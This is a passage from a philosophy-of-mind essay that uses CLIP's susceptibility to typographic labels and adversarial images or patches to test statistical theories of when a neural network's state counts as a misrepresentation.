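Eliasmith could use his reply about the CAT state to argue that the responses are errors after all, if CLIP has another state that depends more strongly on written words. *Dyslexify* (2025) provides some evidence that it does. The researchers added a word to each photograph that didn't match its subject, then trained linear probes to identify the word from CLIP's activations. In the final layer, the probes were right more than 99 per cent of the time for every CLIP model tested. They couldn't have done this by recognising the subject,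 since the word never matched it.

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) also cites work by Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau showing that CLIP's processing of words is separable from its processing of visual content. So the network appears to have the information needed to distinguish a piggy bank from a string of dollar signs. This fits the personal standard, though a successful probe doesn't show that the network has and uses a state for written words.

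The confusion is also systematic. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a handwritten label can make CLIP classify an object as whatever is written on the label, and misleading text reduced accuracy by 26 per cent on average in a test of 99 vision-language models. The paper also cites research that traced the effect to particular components in CLIP's later layers. These mistakes are more like the predator's avoidance of droneflies than like occasional slips caused by noise.

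A classifier that calls a dog a piggy bank makes a social error, because its users want it to identify the animal. It doesn't follow that the unit itself has made an error. A human concept cell can respond to Halle Berry's written name as well as to her picture, and nobody thinks the cell is mistaken when it responds to the name. In a similar example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" may make someone think of dogs without giving them a false belief.

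The statistical rules don't obviously allow for such cases. Under these rules, a state that occurs without its referent is an error, and the only way to avoid the error is to widen the referent. But the word "spider" might activate a spider unit because the unit helps CLIP process the word's meaning. The unit would then refer to spiders without misrepresenting the word as a spider, and the error would occur later, when CLIP used the unit's activation to classify the picture.

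### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is an image altered to fool a network, often in ways a person would hardly notice. Suppose altering a photograph of a cat in this way makes a classifier's DOG unit respond. This looks like an error under Eliasmith's rule, because the same cat triggers the CAT unit in ordinary photographs, and one can treat the alteration as a stimulus condition, much like interference in the camera.

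Altered images are a bigger problem for Usher's rule, because it covers things that could cause a state even if they never have. If altered images trigger DOG with probability 0.99 and dogs trigger it with probability 0.8, condition 1 selects the altered images. DOG would then be in error whenever it responded to an ordinary dog. Usher could exclude "images altered to trigger DOG" on the grounds that the class is defined by its effect on the unit.

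That reply doesn't work for an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that fools a classifier when someone places it in a scene. OpenAI compares the written labels that fool CLIP to such patches. Both work outside the laboratory, but patches take more technology to make. We can define a patch by its printed pattern without mentioning any network. If it triggers DOG with a probability of 0.95, it scores higher than dogs on condition 1. Usher would have to exclude it as an artificial kind or say that a neutral context contains no such patches.

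The average measure doesn't make the patch the sole referent, because patches are rare, but it doesn't exclude "dog or patch". In the original DOG example, dogs are present 5 per cent of the time. Suppose that one moment in 10,000 contains a patch. "Dog or patch" then scores about 0.0003 bits more than "dog". If the network has no separate state for the patch, Eliasmith can't use his reply about CAT. He would have to argue that "dog" is the simpler referent or appeal to the social standard.

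Changing the viewing conditions can help to separate these cases. If an altered picture of a cat triggers CAT again when the camera moves slightly, the picture behaves like a cat in unusual light, and the original response to it is an error by Eliasmith's rule. But if a patch triggers DOG from every angle and in every light, we have no statistical reason to treat it differently from a dog.
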